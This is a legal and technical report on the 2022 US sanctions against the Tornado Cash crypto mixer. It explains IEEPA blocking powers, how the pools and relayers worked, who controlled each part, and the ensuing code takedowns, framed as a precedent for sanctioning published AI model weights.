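# The Tornado Cash sanctions as a precedent for sanctioning published software and AI model weights

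## US blocking sanctions and the legal terms they turn on

Tornado Cash is an open-source program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on its main sanctions list, although by then nobody, including its developers, could change or switch off the central parts of the program. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had no power to block those parts. The case is the nearest thing to a precedent on whether a government can sanction something that its makers have published and that nobody controls. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because in July 2026 the Treasury threatened sanctions over AI models whose developers publish them for anyone to download and run.

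A blocking sanction, the kind at issue here, names a person, freezes that person's property, and forbids Americans to deal with them. It does not ban things, so it applies to software only as someone's property or as something someone supplies. Most of the legal trouble with Tornado Cash follows from this.

### From a declared emergency to a freeze

The power to impose blocking sanctions comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) places the law at the center of the modern US sanctions regime. Before using it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Each new threat needs its own declaration, according to the text of the act reproduced by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of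 the Treasury that runs sanctions. In practice, the requirement is easy to meet, and emergencies often last for years. The emergency over foreign cyberattacks was declared in 2015, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended it for another year in March 2026.

Once an emergency exists, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section lets the president block, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", including its use, transfer and export. These powers are broad, but the Supreme Court has held presidents to the statute's wording. In February 2026 it ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Jayaprakash's *Rethinking the Constitutional Framework for Economic Sanction* describes the decision as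 a rebuke to years of executive overreach.

The next step is an executive order that defines who can be targeted. Two such orders matter for Tornado Cash. Executive Order 13694, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Obama, 2015), declared the cyber emergency and blocked the property of anyone whom the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, finds responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad. A year later, *Executive Order 13722* (Obama, 2016) similarly blocked the property of people who support the North Korean government or its nuclear and missile programs.

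Besides the attackers themselves, both orders cover anyone who has "materially assisted" a target or given it "financial, material, or technological support". OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on this kind of ground. It used the cyber order in August 2022 and added its North Korea powers when it reissued the listing that November, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. OFAC alleged that North Korean hackers had laundered money through the software, but never that North Korea owned or ran it.

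The cyber order has since changed in ways that bear on AI. The 2015 version covered foreign companies that knowingly used stolen trade secrets. In January 2025, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025) extended this to include intellectual property and confidential business information taken by cyber means. It also lowered the threshold for how serious an attack must be. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* describes the old "significant" threshold as gone, though one ground, on unauthorized access to computers, still requires a significant threat. In June 2025, the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* narrowed the order from "any person" to "any foreign person". Separately, a provision enacted by Congress and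 printed alongside the U.S. Code's *Savings provisions* lets the president use IEEPA to block foreign persons who knowingly benefit from significant cyber-espionage against American technology.

The third step is designation, in which OFAC adds a name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, the SDN list. The target gets no warning, because both orders dispense with notice on the ground that a target could move its money instantly. The list holds thousands of names. Under the "50 Percent Rule" in OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a company also counts as blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, even if OFAC has not listed the company.

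The freeze takes effect immediately. The target keeps title to the blocked property but cannot use, sell or withdraw it. Any US person who holds the property must freeze it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. A bank, for example, moves blocked funds into a separate interest-bearing account. According to OFAC's published FAQs, a shipping company that finds a blocked person has an interest in a package must keep the package rather than send it back.

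Besides freezing property, the cyber order bars US persons from providing funds, goods or services to a listed person, or for that person's benefit, and from receiving any from that person. The wording does not require payment, so free work for a listed software project could fall under the ban. "US persons" means citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the United States, and companies organized there, including their foreign branches. Non-US persons face fewer restrictions, but they may not cause a US person to break the rules, and OFAC can list them for materially supporting a target.

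### Person, property and interest

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the appeals court's ruling on Tornado Cash, Judge Don Willett divided the power to block into three elements: a foreign national or person, property, and that person's interest in the property. A bank account in a listed person's name clearly meets all three. Published code can fail any one of them, and the users who sued the Treasury disputed all three.

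Both executive orders define a "person" as an individual or an entity, and an "entity" as a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup or other organization. This definition is broad enough to cover bodies with no legal registration. OFAC treated Tornado Cash as an entity organized through its decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by votes of token holders. It is debatable whether a scattered set of token holders amounts to an entity, and the appeals court did not settle the question.

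IEEPA does not define property. OFAC does, in its regulations, through a very long list that runs roughly as follows:

- money, bank deposits, debts, stocks, bonds and other financial instruments;
- goods, ships, land and leases;
- patents, trademarks and copyrights;
- "services of any nature whatsoever" and "contracts of any nature whatsoever";
- any other property, "tangible or intangible", and any present, future or contingent interest in it.

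The last two items can be read to cover nearly anything, and the Treasury tried to apply them to Tornado Cash. The appeals court held that property, even under OFAC's own definition, has to be something a person can own.

An interest is the legal link between a person and property. The statute requires only "any interest", which can be less than full ownership. The trial court found such an interest in the DAO's profits from the service. OFAC's regulation defines "property" and "property interest" together in a single list, which obscures the distinction, but the two terms still mean different things. Someone can profit from a thing that nobody owns, as a guide does by leading tours up a public mountain, without that profit making the thing property.

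All three elements concern what OFAC can freeze. Even if code is found not to be property, OFAC could still list its developer, or a hacker who uses it, and block that person's property.

### Penalties, licenses and removal

IEEPA has two tiers of punishment. The civil tier applies to any person who commits a violation, regardless of knowledge or intent. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it means that a company that deals with a listed person by mistake has still broken the law. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700, set by OFAC's rule in the Federal Register (2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The 2025 figure still applies because Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts after a government shutdown left them without the inflation figure they needed.

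The fixed maximum penalty applies to every transaction below $188,850, so a forbidden $50 payment carries the same maximum as a forbidden $150,000 one. OFAC's enforcement guidelines can make the actual penalty much lower. If a violation is not egregious and the violator reports it voluntarily, the calculation starts at half the value of the transaction, or $25 for the $50 payment. But a company deciding whether to continue a marginal activity tends to look at the maximum.

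Criminal penalties apply only if the person acted willfully. The maximum is a $1,000,000 fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations.

These rules help explain over-compliance, the refusal of dealings that sanctions do not forbid. A website that hosts free code earns next to nothing from any one project, and good faith is not a complete defense if it misjudges the law. OFAC also reserves the right to change unpublished interpretations without first telling the public. The website therefore has more to lose by keeping the code than by removing it, even where the legal case for removal is weak.

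Some dealings with a blocked person are lawful. A general license permits a class of transactions for anyone who meets its terms, with no application. OFAC grants specific licenses case by case, each allowing one applicant to carry out a particular transaction. After listing Tornado Cash, OFAC told users they could apply for specific licenses to recover funds stuck in the program. The statute also bars the president from regulating some matters, including most personal communication and, under the informational materials exemption, trade in information such as publications and films.

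A listed person can petition OFAC for removal, arguing that the listing was wrong or that circumstances have changed. OFAC's examples of changed circumstances include better behavior and the listed person's death. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Launches New Portal for Requesting Removal from a Sanctions List* (2026) describes an initial review, a full review and reinvestigation, often with questionnaires. Petitioners can ask for the unclassified information behind the decision. Rejected petitioners may reapply, but OFAC tells them in *FAQ 1261* to bring new arguments or evidence. The other route is to sue, as the Tornado Cash users did, arguing that OFAC exceeded its legal authority.

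This procedure is poorly suited to software that nobody runs. OFAC states on its petition page that the ultimate goal of sanctions is to encourage changes in behavior. A bank can drop a client and a company can replace its directors, but the developers of a program that nobody can alter can change only their own conduct, not what the program does.

### The SDN list and the Entity List

News reports often describe a Chinese technology firm as "blacklisted" without saying which list it is on, though the lists have very different effects. The Commerce Department, which administers export rules, maintains the Entity List. This list restricts exports to the firms on it, but it does not freeze their assets or stop Americans from buying or using what they make.

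| | SDN list (Treasury) | Entity List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in the United States | Frozen | Unaffected |
| Selling the firm an advanced US chip | Forbidden | Needs an export license |
| Paying the firm for its software | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Main statute | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |

A developer on the Entity List can therefore lose access to American hardware while American companies go on using its models. The SDN list would cut the commercial tie in both directions. (A firm can be on both lists, and other rules may apply to a particular sale.)

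Commerce has tools besides the list. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a June 2026 order that required the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Like the list, that order concerned American technology going to foreigners. The threats against Chinese model developers concern technology coming into the United States, which is one reason the Treasury's powers matter more there.

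### Source code, deployed code and model weights

Source code is the human-readable text that a programmer writes. Computers usually run a translated version called object code. Anyone may copy, study or print published source code, and a copy does not transfer money by itself.

Deployed code is a program that someone has installed where it can run. In the Tornado Cash case, this means smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a public ledger that many independent computers maintain). Each contract has its own address and runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. An immutable contract is one that nobody can change or remove. After listing Tornado Cash, OFAC told the public that people could still interact with the open-source code, but not with the functions that pooled and paid out funds.

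Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers connect, they make up the whole working model. They look more like object code than source code, since no programmer writes them and nobody can read them as instructions. Once a developer publishes them, though, they spread the way source code does. Each user downloads a separate copy and runs it on a machine they choose. Users don't all send requests to a common address, and the weights don't hold a pool of other people's money.

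## How Tornado Cash worked and who controlled each part

Ethereum is a blockchain on which people hold and send a currency called Ether (ETH). Its ledger is public and permanent, so anyone can look up a payment and see the sender's and recipient's addresses and the amount. Addresses are strings of characters rather than names, but this protects people only until someone connects an address to them. If Alice pays Bob, he learns her address and can see all its past and future payments. Spreading money over several addresses does not help much. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) gives the example of someone who moves the contents of ten addresses into one account, from which anyone can infer that the ten probably have the same owner.

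Mixers hide where coins came from by pooling many people's money. The simplest mixer is a business whose operator takes a customer's coins and later pays the same amount, less a fee, to a new address. The customer has to trust the operator not to steal the coins or keep records. Tornado Cash, which launched in August 2019, replaced the operator with pool contracts, which are smart contracts that take in equal deposits from many users and pay them out to new addresses. A pool contract has to ensure that only depositors can withdraw, and only once per deposit, without revealing on the public ledger which deposit it is paying out.

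### One deposit of 100 ETH

Suppose Alice wants to move 100 ETH to an address that nobody can connect to her. Her software picks two random 248-bit numbers, a nullifier *k* and a secret *r*, which together make up her note. The software displays the note as a line of text, with the currency and amount followed by a long string of digits. Anyone who learns the note can take her money, and if she loses the note, nobody can get the money out.

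The software then runs the two numbers through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short output of fixed length and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The output is her commitment, C = H₁(*k*, *r*). Alice sends 100 ETH and the commitment to the 100 ETH pool contract in one transaction. Everyone can see C and that her address made a deposit, but they cannot work out *k* and *r* from C.

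The contract adds C to a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into a single hash called the root. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only the root remains. A list of eight commitments takes three rounds. To show that a commitment is on that list, a person needs only three other hashes rather than the other seven commitments. Tornado Cash's trees have twenty rounds, so each pool can hold up to 1,048,576 deposits.

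To withdraw, Alice creates a fresh address and uses her own computer to compute a nullifier hash, H₂(*k*), with a different hash function. She also computes a zero-knowledge proof there, which lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Her proof shows, roughly, that she knows a *k* and an *r* whose commitment is somewhere in the tree with a given root, and that the nullifier hash comes from the same *k*. Computing the proof takes about ten seconds, according to Tornado Cash's code documentation. Alice then submits the proof, the root, the nullifier hash and the new address to the contract.

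The contract pays out if the proof is valid and the nullifier hash has not appeared before. It then adds the nullifier hash to a public list. If Alice tries to use the same note again, the same *k* produces the same nullifier hash, so the contract rejects the withdrawal. Making up another *k* would not work, because it would give a different commitment that is not in the tree. An observer who sees both C and the nullifier hash cannot match them without knowing *k*. The proof also covers the destination address, so someone who sees the transaction before it goes through cannot copy the proof and redirect the money.

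The code guarantees that each note can release one deposit's worth, and that nobody without a note can release anything. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, says users withdraw the very tokens they deposited, which is a little generous because a contract holds its Ether as a single balance and doesn't distinguish individual coins. Alice can also use her note to give up her anonymity selectively. An optional compliance tool uses the note to produce a report linking her withdrawal to her deposit, which she can give to a bank that asks where the money came from.

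### Why privacy depends on other users

The cryptography hides which deposit a withdrawal came from, but the list of deposits is public. If Alice is the only person who has ever used the 100 ETH pool, anyone can tell that the 100 ETH leaving it is hers. If five people have each made one deposit, an observer with no other clues has a one in five chance of guessing which deposit funded a withdrawal. The deposits that could have funded a withdrawal are called its anonymity set. Every deposit in a pool is the same size because a deposit of 137.2 ETH followed by a withdrawal of 137.2 ETH would be easy to link. To deposit 300 ETH, a user makes three deposits of 100 ETH.

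Withdrawals do not shrink the set by themselves, because observers can't tell which deposit was withdrawn. But if one of the five users withdraws to the same address they deposited from, observers can rule out that deposit, leaving Alice hidden among four. Nadler and Schär found that a significant number of users had done this. The roots can also reveal which deposits the withdrawals could have come from. Suppose a pool has had ten deposits and five withdrawals, and all five withdrawal proofs refer to the root after the fifth deposit. Then all five withdrawals must come from the first five deposits, and the later deposits provide no cover for them.

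The number of deposits also overstates the number of depositors. If one company made six of the ten deposits, it is the most likely owner of any given withdrawal.

The pools differed greatly in size. By the end of August 2022, users had put almost $8.6 billion into Tornado Cash in about 165,000 deposits, by Nadler and Schär's count. The 100 ETH pool took in 76 percent of the money, in 30,110 deposits. A pool for 10,000 USDT deposits (USDT is a token pegged to the dollar) had received only four, so its users got almost no privacy even though it used the same kind of cryptography.

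Someone who withdraws minutes after depositing, or who reveals their internet address, may be easy to pick out even in a busy pool. In CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020), a spokesperson for the tracing firm Chainalysis said the firm could often follow funds through such tools. The article also quotes a prediction by Gavin Andresen, a former Bitcoin developer, that researchers would one day find 85 percent of Tornado Cash use was not private, because of users' mistakes rather than broken cryptography. Because each user's privacy depends on the other users, anything that scares people away makes a pool less private for those who stay, even if the code never changes.

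### Relayers and their fees

Every Ethereum transaction requires a network fee paid in Ether, and Alice's new address has no Ether. If she sends some from her old address, she creates the link she was trying to avoid.

A relayer solves this by submitting the withdrawal for her and paying the network fee, in return for a cut. In Willett's simplified example, the network fee is 1 ETH and the relayer charges 2 ETH, so 97 of Alice's 100 ETH arrive at the new address. (Real fees were far smaller.) The relayer never holds the 97 ETH and cannot divert it, because the proof fixes the destination. A relayer is a person or firm running a program on an ordinary computer. Willett described relayers as smart contracts run by third parties, but the smart contract is the registry that lists them.

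By April 2022, relayers had to lock up at least 300 TORN, the project's own token, to join that registry. The website chose a relayer for each user at random, favoring relayers that had locked up more TORN and did not overcharge. On most withdrawals through a registered relayer, the registry deducted a fee from the relayer's locked TORN and passed it to people who had locked up TORN to vote.

The size of this fee is unclear. Tornado Cash's *How to become a relayer?* puts it at 0.3 percent of each withdrawal, with some pools exempt, whereas Tornado Cash's *Staking* (2023) puts it at 0.3 percent of the relayer's own charge. If a relayer charged 0.4 ETH on a 100 ETH withdrawal, the fee would be 0.3 ETH by the first description and about 0.001 ETH by the second. The first seems more likely, because the website's formula for choosing relayers gave the best score to those charging 0.33 percent,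 which makes sense if they had to pay 0.3 percent of the whole withdrawal.

Relayers were optional, but whether they were a side feature was disputed. In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas reported the government's figure that 84 percent of Tornado Cash transactions used a relayer.

### How the developers gave up control in 2020

The first Tornado Cash pools had an operator, a single address with special powers. In an early version of the code, shown in the change titled *allow verifier keys update, and an option to permanently disable it*, the operator could stop new deposits, collect a relayer fee and replace the verifier, the code that checks withdrawal proofs. A later change, *remove toggleDeposits*, took away the power to stop deposits but kept the power to replace the verifier. An operator could therefore still have taken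 all the money in a pool by installing a verifier that accepted false proofs.

The developers had a reason to keep this power for a while, because the original verifier was provisional. The type of zero-knowledge proof that Tornado Cash uses depends on parameters computed from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. The usual remedy is a setup ceremony, in which participants take turns mixing their own random number into the parameters and then deleting it. A forger would need every number, so the result is safe if at least one participant deleted theirs.

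Tornado Cash's ceremony finished on 10 May 2020 with 1,114 contributions, 450 from people who identified themselves and 664 from people who stayed anonymous. Nadler and Schär see an advantage in this mix, because identified participants might collude or give in to blackmail, and the anonymous ones might all be one person with many accounts.

This ceremony produced a set of parameters and a new verifier, but it did not change the pool contracts. To make them immutable, the operator still had to do two things on the blockchain: install the new verifier, and then transfer the operator role to the "zero address", a placeholder for which nobody has a key. A comment in the code says the transfer is "supposed to" follow the ceremony, so the software did not force it to happen. Willett's account of the case says the pools became immutable in the ceremony, but the contracts' history does not support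 that.

Reports from the time fit this sequence. On 13 May, The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) called the ceremony a key step toward a system that needs no trust. CoinDesk reported the contract update as a separate event on Monday 18 May. L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, a technical review of the contracts, also lists them as unchanged since 18 May. The operator could therefore still have swapped the verifier for about eight days after the ceremony ended.

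The court's count also needs correcting. Coin Center lists twenty immutable pools among the addresses that OFAC sanctioned in August 2022. Twelve had an operator who gave up the role, and the other eight never had an operator function. Going by Nadler and Schär's day counts, those eight received their first deposits around April 2021, so they cannot have become immutable in a ceremony held eleven months earlier.

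Nobody controlled the main pools by August 2022. But the twelve older pools, whose immutability was central to much of the later litigation, were immutable because whoever held the operator's keys had chosen to make them so. The 1,114 contributors could not have made that change.

The operator also missed some contracts. Coin Center found that ten old contracts on the sanctions list still had an operator in 2022. The operator could still replace the verifier in eight of them, though most of those eight had never been used and the rest had been used only once or twice.

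### TORN and the votes of its holders

After giving up control of the pools, the developers launched a token called TORN on 18 December 2020. Its holders vote on changes to the software around the pools, and together the voters form the Tornado Cash DAO. According to Tornado Cash's documentation, 55 percent of the 10 million TORN was set aside for the DAO's treasury, 30 percent for the founding developers and early supporters, 10 percent for rewards for using the Ether pools, and 5 percent for people who had already used them. The developers therefore kept a financial stake in the service, though they could no longer change the pools.

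Besides serving as marketing, the rewards paid people to enlarge the anonymity sets. In the three days around the launch, the money in the pools rose from $15.54 million to $23.89 million, and The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash's privacy pool value reaches all-time high for 2020* (2020) suggested the token as a possible cause.

A fairly small group of TORN holders can decide the outcome of a proposal. Holders have to lock their TORN in the governance contract before they can vote, and most have never done so. As of October 2026, L2BEAT lists the requirements for passing a proposal as a simple majority and a quorum of 100,000 TORN, about 1 percent of the supply. Anyone can put an accepted proposal into effect after two days. In one vote that autumn, on a small payment to a contributor, holders cast about 163,000 TORN in favor and 458,000 against, out of 2.57 million locked.

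Such a vote can change the relayer registry and pause transfers of TORN. It can also change the list of pools used by the router, a contract that passes deposits and withdrawals on to the pools, but it cannot change the pools themselves. In May 2023, an attacker took over the governance contract by pushing through a malicious proposal. The attacker held all the DAO's powers for a time, but the code of the pools stayed the same. According to The Block's *What is Tornado Cash?*, the attacker stole hundreds of thousands of TORN and swapped most of it for 485 ETH before a later vote returned control to the token holders.

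The outer parts can still seriously harm users. Most people reach the pools through a website that runs in their browser and generates their notes, so a tampered version can steal the notes and with them the deposits. L2BEAT records an exploit of this kind in 2024. TORN holders vote on which version of the site appears under the name tornadocash.eth. Users can avoid the site by running an inspected copy of the code on their own computers, and they can also bypass the router and the registry, but few are likely to go to that trouble.

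In the Texas case, the users described Tornado Cash as a software project made up of smart contracts, and the government described it as an organization that runs a mixing service. Each description fits some of the parts. The government also argued that the developers kept replacing contracts, which left the old ones inoperative. That is true of the abandoned versions, but the main Ether pools have run on the same code since May 2020. The table shows who had power over each part, and who could earn from it, once the relayer registry existed.

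| Part | Who could change it | Who could switch it off | Who could earn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody; the pools charge no fee |
| Relayer registry | TORN voters | TORN voters, though users could still find unlisted relayers | Relayers, from their cut; holders of locked TORN, from the registry's fee |
| Governance contract | TORN voters | TORN voters, by replacing it | Holders of locked TORN |
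| TORN token | TORN voters, as to who may transfer it | TORN voters, by pausing transfers | Anyone who held it, founders included, by selling |
| Website | TORN voters, for the version under tornadocash.eth; the domain's holder, for tornado.cash | The same people, for their own address; copies on users' computers kept working | Nobody directly, though it sent users to registered relayers |
| Code repository | The developers with access to the account | Those developers, or GitHub as the host; copies elsewhere survived | Developers, through donations and grants |

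## The 2022 designation and the removal of the code

On 8 August 2022, OFAC put the Tornado Cash website and many of the contracts on the SDN list as a single entity, "Tornado Cash". In its notice, OFAC (2022) gave 2019 as the entity's founding date and listed a web address and many blockchain addresses, but named no people.

News reports put the number of blockchain addresses between 38 and 45 because the notice repeats some of them. It has 45 entries, but one Ethereum address appears twice and six others appear again as addresses for USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, so there are 38 different addresses. According to Willett, 37 of them were smart contracts, at least twenty of which were immutable, and the other was a donation address.

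Willett wrote that OFAC designated the website and the contracts "as entities". OFAC said they were identifiers for one entity, just as a street address helps a bank recognize a listed company. But OFAC told Americans not to send anything to or through the listed addresses, so for users the listing worked as a ban on the contracts themselves.

### OFAC's reasons and the earlier action against Blender

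The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that criminals and others had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. It itemized much less: over $455 million that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, stole in March 2022, more than $96 million from a June theft at a service called Harmony Bridge, and at least $7.8 million from a theft at another service, Nomad, six days before the listing.

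These sums come to about $559 million, or 8 percent of $7 billion. The $7 billion seems to cover everything that had passed through the software, including legitimate uses, as Edge (2022) pointed out in *Tornado Cash and collateral damage*. According to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash Redesignation*, Chainalysis tied almost 30 percent of $7.6 billion in deposits to illicit actors. That would be about $2.3 billion, a large sum, but Chainalysis did not trace most of the deposits to crime.

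The Treasury designated Tornado Cash under the cyber order, for materially supporting foreign cyberattacks. Brian Nelson, its under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against laundering. His criticism assumed that someone could have imposed them. The developers and TORN voters could have added checks to the website, but nobody could add any to the main pools, which a determined launderer could use without the website.

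OFAC had sanctioned a mixer only once before, when it listed Blender.io on 6 May 2022. Blender had processed over $20.5 million from the same March theft. The thieves took almost $620 million, by the U.S. Treasury's valuation, from a blockchain project linked to the online game Axie Infinity. By the Treasury's figures, Tornado Cash handled about 22 times as much of the stolen money as Blender did.

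The Blender and Tornado Cash listings look alike on paper. The Blender action covered 45 Bitcoin addresses, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Cryptocurrency Mixer Blender for Helping North Korea Launder Millions* (2022). Orrick's *OFAC announces first-ever sanctions against virtual currency mixer* (2022) explains a difference in legal basis, which is that OFAC relied on the North Korea order for Blender and at first only on the cyber order for Tornado Cash. More importantly, Blender was a business that held its customers' coins, so the mixing would stop if its operator gave up.

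In its *Regulatory and Enforcement Alert* (2022), Simpson Thacher found no conventional business attached to Tornado Cash that anyone could shut down. The firm asked whether OFAC had sanctioned an entity or a form of technology, and saw some features of both. Crowell & Moring, in *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), described the action outright as OFAC's first designation of a "non-entity software protocol".

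### The takedowns, 8 to 24 August

That month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that "Tornado Cash" could refer to an open-source project, a set of contracts, a website or the people behind them. Companies had to decide within hours which of these they could no longer deal with.

On Monday 8 August, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, removed the project's repositories, which held the source code and its history, and suspended the main developers' accounts. Roman Semenov, a co-founder whose account was suspended, asked on Twitter whether writing open-source code was now illegal. Bloomberg's *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash's Accounts Are Disabled After US Sanctions* (2022) reported that the website was also gone and that emails to the founders bounced. People were already posting links to copies of the code and backup versions of the site.

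The same day, Circle, the company that issues USDC, and Centre, the consortium behind the token, blocked the listed addresses. They could do this because USDC's issuer can blacklist an address, which stops the tokens there from moving. The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets* put the frozen amount at 75,000 USDC or more and noted that the blacklist included Tornado Cash's USDC pool. The pool's code had not changed, but the pool could no longer pay anyone, including people who had deposited legal money. Blockworks' *Treasury's Tornado Cash Sanctions Have Companies Stepping Back From Users* described this as probably the first freeze of a whole pool rather than one person's account. Ether has no issuer, so nobody could freeze the much larger Ether pools in the same way.

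On Tuesday 9 August, Infura and Alchemy cut off the website's software. Both companies run computers connected to Ethereum, which many websites use to read the blockchain and submit transactions. The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* (2022) reported that users could still reach the contracts by typing commands themselves. The cut-off therefore mainly affected people who needed a working website, probably most users.

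On Friday 12 August, the project's Discord channel went offline. CoinDesk (2022) also reported that some users could not open the website, while others reached it with special browsers. CoinDesk suspected that internet providers were blocking the site, but Bloomberg had found it gone that Monday, so the users with special browsers may have been opening a copy. News also broke on Friday that Dutch authorities had arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, which added to programmers' alarm.

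On Wednesday 24 August, Tether, the Hong Kong company behind the USDT token, said it would not freeze anything unless the authorities told it to. Schwartz (2022) reported in *Tether ignores Treasury's sanction of Tornado Cash* that two of the listed addresses held about $296,000 in USDT, roughly four times the amount of USDC reportedly frozen.

### What the law required

Infura had the simplest case because the Tornado Cash website was its client, and keeping the accounts open would have meant serving a listed entity. Bill Hughes, a lawyer at Infura's American owner, ConsenSys, told The Block that the company had to close the accounts, which seems right.

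Circle also had little choice, since OFAC had listed the exact addresses that held the tokens. It complied under protest. In *Uncharted* (2022), published the next day, the company called it flawed to make an issuer shut down all USDC access across an open-source protocol. Circle had a respectable legal argument. The money in the pool belonged to depositors, so Tornado Cash's interest in it was doubtful. But if Circle had tested this argument by releasing the money, it would have risked a penalty for every withdrawal.

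Tether's obligations are harder to assess. The company said that it was not a US person, did not operate in the United States and did not accept American customers. Two experts whom Schwartz interviewed did not think this necessarily exempted it from the sanctions. Yaya Fanusie of the Center for a New American Security thought it was fairly clear that Tether had to act, because it served US companies. Miller Whitehouse-Levine of the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group, noted that foreign companies can still be liable for facilitating violations by Americans.

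GitHub's actions don't all have the same justification. Free hosting is a service, so GitHub had good reason to close the account of a listed project. Edge, writing for the programmers' news site LWN, conceded that GitHub may have had no choice about the repositories. Edge found the suspension of contributors' personal accounts harder to understand, because no individuals were on the list and the contributors probably had other projects on GitHub, which also disappeared. GitHub told Bloomberg that trade law required it to restrict anyone who "may be using GitHub on behalf of blocked parties", and that it took care not to go further than the law. A co-founder who maintained the project's code might well fit that description, but GitHub could have removed such people's access to the Tornado Cash repositories and left the rest of their work alone.

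The sanctions also did not require GitHub to remove the source code from public view, at least under the interpretation OFAC published five weeks later, which GitHub did not have in August. EFF, which objected strongly to the loss of the code, later described the removal as an understandable result of the listing. If GitHub, with access to Microsoft's lawyers, could not tell which parts of the project it was allowed to host, smaller hosts were unlikely to be able to.

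The removal did very little to stop money laundering. The contracts on Ethereum do not depend on GitHub, and every programmer who had downloaded a repository had its full history. Edge suspected that thousands of copies existed and that attempts to suppress the code would only spread it.

### Payments that nobody could refuse

On 9 August, somebody began sending small amounts of ETH from Tornado Cash to the publicly known addresses of famous people, apparently in protest. The industry calls such payments "dusting". Recipients included the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon, the YouTuber Logan Paul and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Block's *Crypto notables are being sent ETH from sanctioned Tornado Cash wallets* gave the amount as 0.1 ETH each. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash 'Dust Attack'* reported that the analytics firm PeckShield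 had counted more than 600 recipients and put the amount at 0.01 ETH, or about $19.

Recipients cannot decline an Ethereum payment. American recipients now held coins from a listed address and could be civilly liable regardless of intent. Criminal prosecution was unlikely because it requires willful conduct, as Kitco's *Tornado Cash saga escalates as popular influencers get banned* (2022) noted. On OFAC's reading, though, recipients had to freeze the coins and report them. Freezing them was awkward because the $19 is not held separately from the owner's other Ether.

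This reading stretches the idea of an interest quite far, since it implies that Tornado Cash kept a legal stake in coins after a stranger had withdrawn them and given them away. *OFAC FAQ 1078*, a commentary by TURBOFAC, a research service for sanctions lawyers, calls the determination notable and unusual.

Some companies then went further than OFAC. Aave, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, screened visitors to its website with data from the tracing firm TRM Labs. The data flagged every wallet that had interacted with Tornado Cash after the listing, including dusted ones. Aave's site blocked Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, after he received dust. Users of the exchanges Uniswap and Balancer reported similar blocks. Aave soon fixed the problem and said that TRM's data was accurate but its own website had mishandled it.

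The blocks were clearly over-compliance, because the recipients were not on the sanctions list and at most a few dollars in each wallet were blocked property. OFAC had no rule that every address that had dealt with Tornado Cash must be added to the list, though Kitco reported that the sanctions required this. Users could also easily get around the blocks, since all three services run on contracts that anyone can reach through a different website.

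OFAC addressed dusting on 13 September. It said that its rules "technically" applied, but that it would not prioritize enforcement against late reports if the coins had no other link to sanctions. This helped people who had missed the ten-day deadline, but they still owed a report and could not spend the dust, even if it was worth only $19. In November, OFAC added that they could apply for a license to spend it.

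### Matthew Green's copy and the September guidance

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had used the Tornado Cash code in his research and his classes on privacy technology. After GitHub removed it, he posted a fork there, which is a copy that can be developed independently. In a message on 22 August, which Bitcoinist reproduced, he wrote that he wanted the code to stay easily accessible on a major site. He added that his copy came from someone else's, so it wasn't the only one.

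EFF represented Green. Its lawyers argued that he was publishing independently, so neither he nor GitHub was dealing with the listed entity by making the code available. They also argued that the Constitution protects code as speech. The republication was a useful test case because Green posted the same code on the same site, for teaching and research, and had no role in running the mixer.

EFF wrote to OFAC about Green and received no substantive answer. A few weeks later, on 13 September, OFAC published answers to four frequently asked questions, which Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022) reproduced in full. Six users had sued OFAC days earlier, according to Willkie's *OFAC issues 4 new FAQs to address the Tornado Cash designation* (2022).

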